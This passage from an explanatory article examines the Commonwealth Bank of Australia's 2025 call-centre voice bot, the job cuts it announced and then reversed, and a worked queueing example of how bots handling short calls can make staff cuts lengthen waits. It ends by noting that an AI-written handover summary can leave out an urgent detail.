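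An opt-out also depends on how many staff are available to answer customers. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot on its customer enquiries line in 2025 and announced in July that it would cut 45 jobs. It wanted the bot to handle simple requests and free staff for those needing "empathy and experience", according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. A spokesman quoted in Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) said the bank's investment in technology was making it easier and faster for customers to get help.

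CBA said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union called this a lie. TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn* reports that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank had to concede that calls had risen. On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised to the employees. It admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to Cootamundra Herald's *Commonwealth Bank reverses AI chatbot job cuts, admits error*.

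Both accounts of the calls could be partly true. A bot can leave a bank with 2,000 fewer calls a week than it would otherwise have had, even if the total grows for other reasons. Overtime suggests that customers were waiting longer, but it does not measure how long.

A bank can easily overestimate how much work a bot saves, because bots tend to handle the shorter calls. Suppose a call centre gets 100 calls an hour. Thirty are simple and take 80 seconds each, and the other 70 take eight minutes each. A bot that handles all the simple calls removes 30% of the calls but only 40 of the 600 minutes of work, or about 7%. The table gives approximate waiting times from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up.

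| | Calls to staff per hour | Staff | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bot | 100 | 12 | 80 seconds |
| With the bot and the same staff | 70 | 12 | 1 minute |
| With the bot and two fewer staff | 70 | 10 | 9 minutes |

Waits shorten slightly if the bank keeps all 12 jobs, but become about nine times as long if it cuts two. The bank would offer the same opt-out in either case. A customer with a blocked card might well give up during a nine-minute wait and go back to the bot, and the bank might then count her as a satisfied user. The bank would learn more by recording how long people wait after asking for a person and how many hang up.

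An employee who takes over from a chatbot may also have to rely on AI-written text if the software summarises the conversation. Suppose a customer told the bot that her card was blocked and her rent was due the same day, but the summary mentions only the card. The employee might then put the request in the ordinary queue. Reading the summary back to the customer takes a few seconds and lets her add the rent, which is a quicker check than most reviewers of credit memos have.
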